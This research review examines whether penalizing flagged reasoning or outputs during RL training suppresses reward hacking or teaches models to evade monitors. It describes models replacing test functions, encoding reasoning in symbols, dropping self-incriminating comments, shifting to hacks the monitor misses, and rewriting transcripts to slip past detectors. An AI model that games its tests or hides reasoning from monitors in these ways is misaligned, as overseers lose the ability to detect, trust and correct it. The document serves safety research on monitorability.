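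*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes a clear case of omission. The researchers gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model two school mathematics problems at a time and rewarded it for solving the second. A language model lowered the reward if the reasoning about the first problem contained work on the second. The model wrote empty text for the first problem and solved the second 96.5% of the time. Deleting the empty text reduced accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy, so the text's content had contributed nothing. The model did not need to hide its work because it could still reason about the second problem in the space meant for it.

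The same study provides evidence of internal reasoning. The researchers told 13 models to answer arithmetic questions either immediately or after a fixed stretch of filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Because the filler was the same for every question, it gave a monitor no information about the answer. Several other models gained nothing, and in one test on Qwen the benefit persisted even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so extra work on the problem can't explain every gain. Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning gave Qwen a lasting benefit from filler, which is some reason to doubt that a monitor penalty would easily teach a model to reason this way.

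### Tracking a coin without naming its sides

Skaf and colleagues were the first to show that a model trained with a penalty can keep the reasoning it needs but reword it. In their coin-flip task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to work out a coin's final side from its starting side and whether each flip changed the side showing. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty if a text search found either side named in its reasoning.

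To keep the model from simply omitting its reasoning, the researchers subtracted 2 from the reward for any response of 30 tokens or fewer. They also withheld the word penalties for the first few training steps so the model could learn the task. In the successful run, the model replaced the names of the coin's two sides with arbitrary symbols and kept tracking the coin through each flip.

To test whether the model was using those symbols, they then wrote the start of its reasoning for 320 prompts and let it continue.

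| Text supplied at the start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| A neutral label for the first flip | 98% |
| The label and the symbol for one side | 56% |
| The label and the symbol for the other side | 55% |

For each prompt, only one of the two symbols is right. Each flip is described relative to the one before, so a wrong state after the first flip makes every later state wrong, including the last. A model that reads the coin's state from its own text should therefore score about 50% on average across the two symbols. A model that tracked the coin internally and didn't use the symbols it wrote would have stayed near 98%.

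The results are also below the 74% or so that a model would score if it spotted the wrong symbols and then guessed. If accuracy remained 98% when the supplied symbol was right, it must have been only about 13% when the symbol was wrong, which means the model usually carried the error through to its answer.

Overall accuracy can't confirm that breakdown, because a model would also score about 50% if a supplied symbol confused it so much that it guessed on every prompt. The neutral label shows only that supplied text doesn't confuse the model in general. But Skaf and colleagues also read the outputs and found that the model continued from the altered state as if it were part of its own earlier reasoning, which is more consistent with carrying the error forward than with guessing.

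The test shows that the model used its written state, but not that it needed it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) note in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can in principle compute this sort of two-state sequence internally.

### Unseen names and failed runs

In a second task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed. The penalty applied to the characters' names, and the test stories included names absent from training. In both training and test stories, the model began to replace or alter the real names. The substitutions appeared in the test stories almost as soon as the penalty began, so the model had learned more than a fixed list of replacements. Its score dipped when names nearly disappeared and recovered as the substitutions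 spread, which suggests that it needed some way to refer to the characters. But Skaf and colleagues ran the prefill test only on coin flips, so the evidence that the model relies on the reworded text is weaker here.

Only one of three coin-flip runs converged within six hours, despite extensive tuning. Training went faster when the researchers told the model which substitutes to use or mixed ready-made successful answers into its training data, so the main obstacle seems to have been finding a workable substitute.

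The model found substitutes with a related meaning more easily. In a multiplication task, the researchers penalized a list of ways to write the operation and expanded the list twice, eventually to about 70 entries. Each time, the model found an equivalent that wasn't on the list, and each run took less than two hours. But a language model reading the text would probably understand a substitute that keeps its ordinary meaning.

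These experiments detected penalized words with a text search, which is the main limit on what they imply for reasoning monitors. A text search checks for particular strings, while a language model can follow the argument and notice that two unfamiliar symbols stand for the sides of a coin. Schulz and colleagues consider the reworded reasoning still legible. The tasks also didn't involve reward hacking. The model earned its reward by answering correctly and needed the penalized words for that honest work, so the results can't show how a penalty affects the choice between hacking and honesty.

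### Reasoning inside innocent-looking text

Reasoning that a model needs for its task would have to look as if it were about something else to evade a monitor that is a capable language model. This is called steganographic reasoning, after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary material. Schulz and colleagues measured how hard steganographic reasoning is to learn and compared it with two simpler abilities, which are hiding a message that the prompt supplies, which requires no computation, and reasoning in an obviously strange code.

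For steganographic reasoning, the model had to answer an ordinary question while tracking a separate calculation in the details of its answer. GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious the answer looked, without knowing the code. The researchers switched off the chain of thought and studied the visible answer, so that poor control over the chain of thought wouldn't obscure the result. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on a calculation with two possible states, for which guessing is 50% accurate. They also fine-tuned six models with 30 to 975 billion parameters on worked examples of calculations with three or five states.

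| Training method | Openly encoded reasoning | Hidden message | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, code supplied | Near-perfect almost at once | Near-perfect in about 100 steps | 69% after 760 steps |
| Reinforcement learning, model designs the code | 98% within 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |
| Fine-tuning, steps to reach 95% | At most 200 | 300–2,100 | 900–10,200 in six of 11 cases, not reached in five |

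When fine-tuning produced steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as training a model to hide a supplied message. Most of the unsuccessful runs lasted about ten times as many steps as the same model had needed to learn to hide messages, but two lasted only twice as many.

Even the 69% overstates what the model learned. Each sequence had five values, and the final model got the first one right but was close to guessing from the third onward. Two correct values and three guesses would average 70%. The model probably worked out the first couple of values internally and wrote them down, but didn't use its text to compute the rest.

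The successful runs support this interpretation. In a test similar to the coin-flip prefill, the researchers changed one value in a model's hidden calculation and let it continue. When the error came after the first three or four values, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most continued from the wrong value, and the others produced values that matched neither the correct sequence nor the altered one. When the error came earlier, some models recovered, presumably because they could still recompute a short sequence internally.

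Steganographic reasoning was easier when the visible task called for many arbitrary choices. The Qwen model then learned it within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 needed only instructions and examples, and got 92% accuracy on the hidden calculation, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any reasoning. None of the other eight models succeeded from the prompt. Schulz and colleagues suggest that arbitrary choices help because the model doesn't have to do useful work on the visible task at the same point in the text. They warn that agents' records also contain many such choices, such as variable names.

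A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the same task when the reward depended only on the final answer and the monitor's rating, and didn't require the model to use the hidden text for its calculation. The 35-billion-parameter model didn't learn the task under this reward. The larger model's answers still looked fairly suspicious, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 10.

### What this implies for longer hacks

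These results make it unlikely that a modest monitor penalty would quickly teach today's models to hide the plan for a long hack in innocent-looking reasoning. Schulz and colleagues described the task to their models and usually supplied the code, and in most of their training runs the reward or the worked examples covered each step of the hidden calculation. Ordinary training with a monitor penalty provides none of this help. The hidden calculations were also simple, with at most five possible states, whereas a plan to hack a software project would involve files, commands and the order in which to use them.

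Even an open code is harder to use for full sentences than for a few states. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) found that prompting alone did not get any of the open-weight models they tested to reason coherently in a simple letter-substitution cipher. They had to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model to reason that way.

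If a hack needs long written reasoning, a penalty should tend either to make the hack fail more often or to make the model reword its reasoning in a way that a capable monitor can still follow. In the earlier incentive condition, more failures would lower $q$, the success rate of unstated hacks, and so favor honest attempts.

Caution is warranted because Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models only by prompting them, and the models that succeeded from prompting or from the final-answer reward were the more capable ones. Learning can also be sudden. During fine-tuning on one task, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model got fewer than 10% of complete sequences right until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 steps. An early test that finds no steganographic reasoning could therefore soon be out of date.

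A monitor can also miss something in necessary reasoning even when the model doesn't write in code. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied thyroid diagnoses that Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of getting right without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. The researchers then took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and added the sex to the prompt, keeping the reasoning fixed. Only about 7% of the effect remained, so most of the influence had operated through the reasoning. A slight bias spread over many ordinary steps could work this way. A complicated hack is probably harder to leave unmentioned, because it needs a series of steps devoted to planning it. Bürger and colleagues expect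 monitoring to become reliable when that series is long enough.

### Coding hacks that need no written plan

Many coding hacks are too short for any of this to protect a monitor. Bürger and colleagues use hard-coded unit tests as an example of a hack that needs no written reasoning. A harder programming problem doesn't necessarily change that, because what matters is how complicated the hack is. The model may need to reason at length before it finds that it can't solve the problem, but it can then hard-code the expected answers without writing out a plan.

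The missed hacks on MBPP, including the nested-tuple example, are therefore most likely cases of omission. Deleting the reasoning and sampling the program again would test this, since a model that didn't need the reasoning should hard-code about as often without it.

A stronger reasoning monitor may catch reasoning that the model has reworded, but it can't find a plan that the model never wrote. To catch omitted reasoning, developers have to run hidden tests on the program, use a monitor that reads its code, or use probes on the model's activations.

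The range of hacks that need no written plan is also growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took the institute's tests and, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

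This change may have causes other than monitor penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to some changes in model architecture and to base models that predict text more accurately. It also links reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to models' greater control over what their written reasoning contains, which could make rewording easier. A new model may be able to carry out a hack without a written plan even if its predecessor needed one. Developers who rely on models needing to plan a hack in writing would have to measure that need again for each new model, for example by testing how often the model can carry out the hack with its reasoning switched off.

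## A coding task where penalties did suppress test tampering

Penalizing flagged rollouts sometimes works as intended. In experiments that Wong and colleagues first published in December 2025, a small model learned to replace the tests that graded its code, and penalties kept this rare in 14 of 15 runs. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors judged its code or its activations. Penalties worked much less well in 2026, when the runs were longer and the monitors knew less about the hack. Comparing the two rounds helps explain when a penalty corrects a model and when the model evades it.

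### Replacing the test function

The task uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. A function called run_tests(), which is named in the prompt, evaluates the solution. If the model's answer defines its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real one. A solution that passes earns 3 points, and valid code earns another 0.5. An output counts as a hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones.

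Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Nobody told it about the loophole or fine-tuned it on hacks, but without a monitor it was hacking regularly after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of evaluation answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of its replacement functions returned without checking anything, while others printed results instead of comparing them with the right answers.

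Confusion about the purpose of run_tests() may explain part of this. In a single run whose prompt explained that the function raises an error when a test fails, the hack rate was about 21%.

Outsiders can run this experiment, unlike the original one at OpenAI. Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, a funding page for the project, lists computing costs of $7,909 for the first round. In a comment on the page, an outside user reports that the code replicates.

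### Penalties from five monitors

In the penalized runs, the model lost 3 points when a monitor flagged it, as many as it earned for a correct solution. One monitor used ground-truth labels. Two others used the same labels with random errors, so that one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The fourth was a probe trained on hacks from models that had already learned this loophole and two similar ones. The fifth was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose instructions listed replacing the evaluation function as an example of a hack. Each monitor had three runs of 200 steps.

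| Monitor behind the penalty | Accuracy | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% |
| Ground truth with random errors | 90% | 15% on average, from one run of three |
| Ground truth with random errors | 70% | No run above 20% |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% |

The ground-truth result is close to what a repaired reward would give. A hack that loses 3 points still scores 0.5, the same as valid code that fails the tests, so the model gains nothing by hacking. More surprisingly, these models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, and the researchers don't know why.

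The failed run with the 90% monitor shows how a small error rate can leave hacking with a higher expected reward than honest attempts. The monitor missed one hack in ten. A hack received 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. Honest attempts averaged about 1.25 across problems, but GRPO compares rollouts only within a problem. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt receives at most 0.5, less than the average hack. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

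By the same arithmetic, a hack earned 1.4 under the 70% monitor, yet the model didn't hack heavily in any of the three runs. Perhaps it rarely tried the hack in those runs, or the noisier reward slowed all its learning. Three runs per monitor are too few to settle this. They are also too few to show that the probe was better than the 90% monitor, since the probe failed in none of its three runs and the monitor failed in one.

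The probe's 80% accuracy is almost no evidence of its recall, because hacks were so rare. Each run produced 51,200 rollouts, and with the probe penalty no run contained more than 3 hacks and 10 failed or unnecessary attempts. The probe's errors were therefore almost all false positives, on about a fifth of the other rollouts. At the model's initial rate, a run would have contained about 46 hacks and attempts, so the penalty seems to have discouraged tampering from the beginning. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of the hack.

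The judge's low accuracy also came largely from false positives. It flagged roughly 85 to 95% of hacks during training, but in runs with few hacks, 50% accuracy means it also flagged about half of the programs without hacks. The judge's penalties suppressed hacking, but the models learned noticeably less programming than with the probe or the ground-truth monitor.

### Discarding flagged rollouts

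Instead of penalizing flagged rollouts, a developer can discard them from the training update. In the December runs, this worked less well than penalizing them. Four of the 15 runs that discarded flagged rollouts ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one of the 15 penalized runs. Discarding had seemed safer because the model no longer gets more reward for avoiding a flag than for an ordinary failure. At equal monitor accuracy, however, models trained with discarding could solve about 2.3 percentage points more problems.

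Discarding flagged outputs was not safe even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues trained with ten seeds for 400 steps, and hacking took over in four runs although the monitor removed every hack from the update. The labels counted an output as a hack only if its program was wrong, so a correct program that also replaced the tests stayed in training and earned full reward.

In a group of four rollouts, for example, the rewards with the penalty are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If one rollout is discarded instead, only the remaining three count toward the mean and standard deviation.

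| Rollout | Replaces the tests | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | No | +1 | +0.71 |
| Correct program | Yes | +1 | +0.71 |
| Hack | Yes | −1 | None |
| Incorrect program | No | −1 | −1.41 |

With the penalty, the two rollouts that replace the tests cancel each other out. Discarding leaves only one of them, and its advantage is positive, so training encourages the model to replace the tests. Once the model does this routinely, it can hack any problem it fails to solve.

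Discarding flagged rollouts also shrinks the batch. In one December run, the probe flagged more than half of all rollouts, and the few hacks it missed made up a growing share of what remained. Correct solutions were rare, so those hacks had a large effect on each update.

The monitors seem to have become worse in the runs that ended in hacking, where their accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. It changed little in the other runs. In one run that discarded whatever the judge flagged, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs, and the judge was right much less than half the time on the longest answers. In another run, hacks that the probe missed tended to have more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. These examples come from one or two runs each, and the researchers present them as possible evasion.

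### Longer runs with less informed monitors

Wong and colleagues found much stronger evidence of evasion in the follow-up, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They used ten seeds per setting and trained for 400 steps. They also gave the monitors less help, using a main probe trained on general examples of deception and giving the new judge, Qwen3 235B, a generic description of reward hacking that didn't mention this loophole. Most runs with an ordinary penalty from either monitor now ended in hacking.

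Better knowledge of the hack probably explains more of the difference than the shorter training. In the follow-up, the probe trained on hacks from the same environment suppressed hacking for all 400 steps. The comparison is slightly imperfect because those runs used somewhat easier problems, according to the paper's appendix.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well its penalty would suppress hacking. The judge initially classified 86% of outputs correctly, but penalties from monitors with random errors and only 70% accuracy worked at least as well. A real judge has consistent weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit, whereas no feature of the model's output makes a random error more likely.

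To identify those weaknesses, the researchers used language models to look for features that distinguished the hacks the judge missed. They then compared how common each feature was in hacks from runs with and without the penalty.

| Feature of the hack | No monitor | Judge penalty | Correlation with being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment admitting that the code is broken, unfinished or inefficient | 42% | 6% | +0.17 |
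| Remark about the test function, such as calling it a placeholder | 37% | 13% | +0.03 |
| Explanation of the approach after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Printed test results with labels | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |

The first row closely resembles what happened to the chain of thought in the MBPP experiments. The judge caught hacks more easily when they had a frank comment, despite instructions to focus on what the code does and not to trust comments. Under the penalty, such comments nearly disappeared while the hacking continued. But all four correlations are weak, and the last three are close to zero, so these features can't explain most of the judge's decline.

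The evasion carried over to judges that had no part in training. Across the first three seeds, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge behind the penalty and by 30 to 34% for three other judges. A second judge kept out of the reward to check the first may therefore become less accurate too.

A monitor can lose recall even when the penalty succeeds. In the run where the model never hacked but its activations still shifted away from a very sensitive probe, the probe's recall on a saved set of hacks from other models fell from 89% to 48%. The trained model's own output would not have revealed this drop.

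### Designs that reduced hacking

Several changes helped, but most had drawbacks. Halving the penalty made it ineffective, and the model learned the hack without first learning to evade the monitor. Doubling it suppressed hacking better, but when the penalty also rose gradually with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned its input. These incorrect answers avoided the penalty that most other attempts received.

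More capable judges remained more effective during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each caught 67% of hacks before training, but models trained against GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

Without a monitor, fewer runs hacked when the problems were easier. All ten runs hacked on the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only six did on a set it initially solved 49% of the time. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems barely changed the final rates, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

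Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar effect in a different pair of models that could rewrite their own tests. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B still turned to hacking. Both models turned to hacking sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Hacking also declined temporarily with no monitor at all. The models' first attempts to rewrite the tests failed, and they returned to honest work for about 15 steps before finding replacement tests that always passed. An early decline in a penalized run is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it.

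Wu and Tang also tried a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given a general description of hacking. It reduced the hack rate from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama. These reductions by an outside group are substantial, but the remaining rates are far above the near-zero rates of the best December runs.

Wong and colleagues built two environments outside programming to test whether their lessons applied elsewhere. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In the other, it writes short biographies and learns to invent facts under a reward that gives double weight to the number of factual claims. The improved designs flagged outputs more readily and used easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, for probes, discarded flagged outputs instead of penalizing them.

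| Change in hacking compared with no monitor | Medical advice | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe penalty | No reduction | No reduction |
| Improved probe design | −22.4 points | −9 points |
| Ordinary judge penalty | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Improved judge design | −23.2 points | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the faulty reward. The biography probe did much worse. It had caught 68% of hacks in its validation data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The judge worked well on the biography task, so the hacks there could be detected.

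The conference abstract by Wong and colleagues describes reductions from 70–100% to 0%. Their full paper of November 2026 makes more cautious claims. It reports that some designs returned hacking to pre-training levels, but that no method eliminated it without hurting performance. The designs also relied on information a developer may lack. The researchers chose the thresholds for the medical and biography probes using labeled hacks from the same environments.

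### Evidence that a hack can't do without

The text classifier from Jiang and colleagues that held up in training checked for something the hack requires. The best December results probably have the same explanation, since every successful hack here has to define run_tests() in the output.

A model can leave a hack out of its chain of thought and still submit it, as on MBPP. The LeetCode experiments don't contradict the loss of recall in reasoning monitors, because the researchers turned the model's reasoning off and the penalty had no chain of thought to change. The closest thing to reasoning in these outputs was the comments, and the penalty removed admissions from them while leaving the hack in place.

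However, inseparable evidence protects against only one kind of hack. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every instance of the first method and none of the others.

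With a penalty on flagged rollouts, the model completely stopped replacing the test. Instead, it removed the rule in about 26% of its outputs, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor's log would have recorded no hacks. Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on six toy tasks. Whether they penalized or discarded flagged outputs, the model ended up using almost only hacks that the monitor couldn't see. They chose these tasks because penalties fail on them, so we can't tell from the results how often this happens in practice.

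The model changed its behavior on this task, whereas on MBPP it kept using the same hack but wrote about it differently. Recall falls in both cases. Having the monitor read the code as well as the reasoning makes the MBPP kind of evasion harder, but it doesn't help if the model moves to a hack the monitor hasn't learned to recognize.

A direct comparison would require running the LeetCode environment with reasoning turned on. One set of runs would be penalized by a monitor that reads only the code, and another by a monitor that reads only the reasoning. A replacement test function can be a single line, so the model probably wouldn't need to plan it in writing. If so, the reasoning monitor should lose recall much as it did on MBPP, while a well-informed code monitor should keep most of its recall. The December researchers named reasoning models as a next step, but the follow-up also left reasoning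 off.

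## Reasoning accidentally shown to graders in production training

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during the training of released models. These errors were in effect unplanned monitor-penalty experiments on far larger models, with much weaker pressure on the reasoning. The available evidence suggests they did little damage to monitoring. But the checks were too coarse to rule out the loss of rare admissions, and nobody outside the companies knows how much pressure the models received.

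### Reward code with access to the reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small set of customers that April. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score a response by how much people would probably like it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

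Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents at Anthropic. During Opus 4.6's training, a separate error showed graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether avoiding this was a priority.

Redwood thinks that checking the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 misses all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. The same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of including a case of the smaller error. Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a saved episode and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable process for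 catching such errors before training.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so the model wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording. But that test can't detect reasoning that the model leaves out.

A second, less reassuring result comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains, and considers it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities. However, the immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error,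 so the error alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Mythos Preview is also much more capable in general.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's article asked whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between the three areas affected by the error and software engineering, which wasn't affected. The answer could help separate these explanations. A difference would suggest that the error was responsible, but finding none wouldn't rule it out, because concealment can spread to tasks that were never penalized.

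### How access can become a penalty

A grader that sees the reasoning puts no pressure on it unless the reasoning changes the score. Code that extracts a final answer and compares it with the correct one gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. A preference model might instead mark a response down because the reasoning admits to a shortcut. The total reward can be written as

$$R = S(y) + d(c, y)$$

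where $y$ is the output, $c$ is the chain of thought, $S$ is the score the output would have received on its own, and $d$ is the change caused by seeing the reasoning. A monitor penalty fixes $d$ at $-\lambda$ whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. With accidental access, nobody has chosen $d$. It may be zero for nearly every rollout, and it may be positive for some, for example if confident reasoning persuades the grader that a wrong answer is right.

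Anthropic's 8% figure counts the episodes in which reasoning could have affected the reward, whether or not it did. Most of the affected graders were presumably scoring how well the model did its task, not looking for signs of cheating. This is the main reason not to read the figure as 8% of a full monitor penalty.

A test of Anthropic's training monitor shows how much a monitor's feedback can help a model evade detection. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of the detected hacks to make them harder to catch. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still triggered a severe alert. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered one.

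Training with a monitor penalty also gives the model repeated feedback, though only as a number. Anthropic considers the repeated-rewrite test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. It also decided not to measure how well models keep secrets after being trained directly against a monitor that reads their reasoning, because it expects the scores would be unrealistically high.

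### Two checks at OpenAI

OpenAI discovered its errors after building a system that automatically detects when training exposes the chain of thought to a grader. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's account before publication, the system found that language-model graders had received the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of that model's rollouts. Redwood had praised OpenAI in an earlier article on Anthropic for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, which illustrates how little outsiders can tell about training unless developers disclose it.

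OpenAI concluded that the errors were unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood describes two lines of evidence for this. First, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. These scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which saw the reasoning.

The second check tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. The score comes from *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper that combines results from a suite of tests using g-mean². A steady score could still hide a loss if something else in training improved monitorability at the same time. OpenAI addressed this for GPT-5.4 Instant by rerunning the training, and found the score unaffected. It didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence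 for that model doesn't include the closest thing to a control run.

Together, the checks make a large effect unlikely. Anwar and colleagues found that recall on MBPP dropped under a full penalty, and either kind of measurement would easily have detected a drop that large.

### A loss too rare for either check

Redwood Research objects that both checks could miss a small but important change. In its hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning refers to power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader gives those trajectories a lower reward and scores all others as it would have without access to the reasoning. During training, the model learns not to mention such goals, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

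The share of all trajectories involved would be

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$$

or 15 in a million. Redwood gives the product as 0.00015, which is 150 in a million and ten times too high. The correct figure makes the change even harder to notice, but it also means that less training would have pushed the model toward silence.

The first check would miss this because graders disagree for many other reasons. Redwood thinks two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ. An effect limited to 0.1% of trajectories would raise that to 3.1% at most. Telling those rates apart in random samples would take more than 200,000 scored trajectories for each pair of graders. It would be much more efficient to search for trajectories that mention the trait and compare the graders only on those.

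The monitorability score would miss the change for another reason. It depends on how well a monitor detects the behaviors in its test suite, and in Redwood's scenario the reasoning about those behaviors doesn't change. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions about as often as before, but the developer would lose evidence about the model's goals and could misjudge whether the model is safe to release.

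Redwood thinks it unlikely that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things, and puts the chance at perhaps 3%. It notes that OpenAI's staff, or the models they use to look for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to notice such statements if they occurred at a rate of one in a thousand. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they also considered such suppression unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

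Overall, Redwood concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. That figure is a subjective estimate and depends to some extent on trusting OpenAI. Redwood writes that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively. However, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

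### Why nobody can plot dose against damage

A dose-response curve would show how much recall a monitor loses as the pressure on the reasoning increases. A developer could then estimate the most pressure an error might have applied and read the expected loss of recall off the curve. The open-model experiments provide very few points at the low end of the curve because they mostly used full penalties on every rollout. They also used much smaller models than those in production training.

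It is also uncertain how much of the training put pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been trained under some pressure. In the scenario where a trait is mentioned 0.1% of the time, the figure would be 150 million. OpenAI knows the real scale of its training but treats it as commercially sensitive.

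Whether 150 million tokens is a small amount of training depends on whether training is measured in tokens or rollouts. Each 400-step run by Wong and colleagues contained 102,400 rollouts, or about 100 million tokens if a rollout averages 1,000. By token count, the trait in Redwood's scenario could have received more training pressure than an entire academic run applies. But production rollouts can be very long, and if each is 50,000 tokens, 150 million tokens is only 3,000 rollouts. The number of rollouts may be the better measure, because a grader typically gives each rollout one reward.

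Redwood proposes a rule for converting weak pressure into an equivalent amount of strong pressure. If the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward, training on $N$ trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ trajectories where the reasoning entirely determines the reward. This follows for the simplest training algorithms with small learning rates, because the average update is proportional to the reward. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the rule, but expects the teams running frontier training to know much more about it.

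GRPO can break this proportionality, since it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose four rollouts would all have scored 7 out of 10, but the grader takes a point off one of them because of its reasoning. Their advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Taking off five points would give the same advantages. A small penalty for certain reasoning can therefore have as much effect as a large one when the outputs are otherwise tied. Whether this matters for GPT-5.4 Thinking depends on the algorithm OpenAI used.

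The effect may not be proportional to the dose either. Suppose a model leaves an admission out of 0.1% of the rollouts where it would be relevant, and each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of leaving it out by 32. This matches the exponential growth assumed in the earlier model of stated and unstated hacks. The model would omit the admission about 3% of the time after one unit, about 50% after two, and 97% after three. An experiment that stopped after one unit would find almost no change, even though three units would remove the admission almost completely.

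OpenAI ran several experiments with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and these were not enough to change properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded. All but one put pressure on more samples than training did for any affected released model. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But other properties may change at different speeds, and Redwood would like the experiments repeated with rare statements about misaligned goals.

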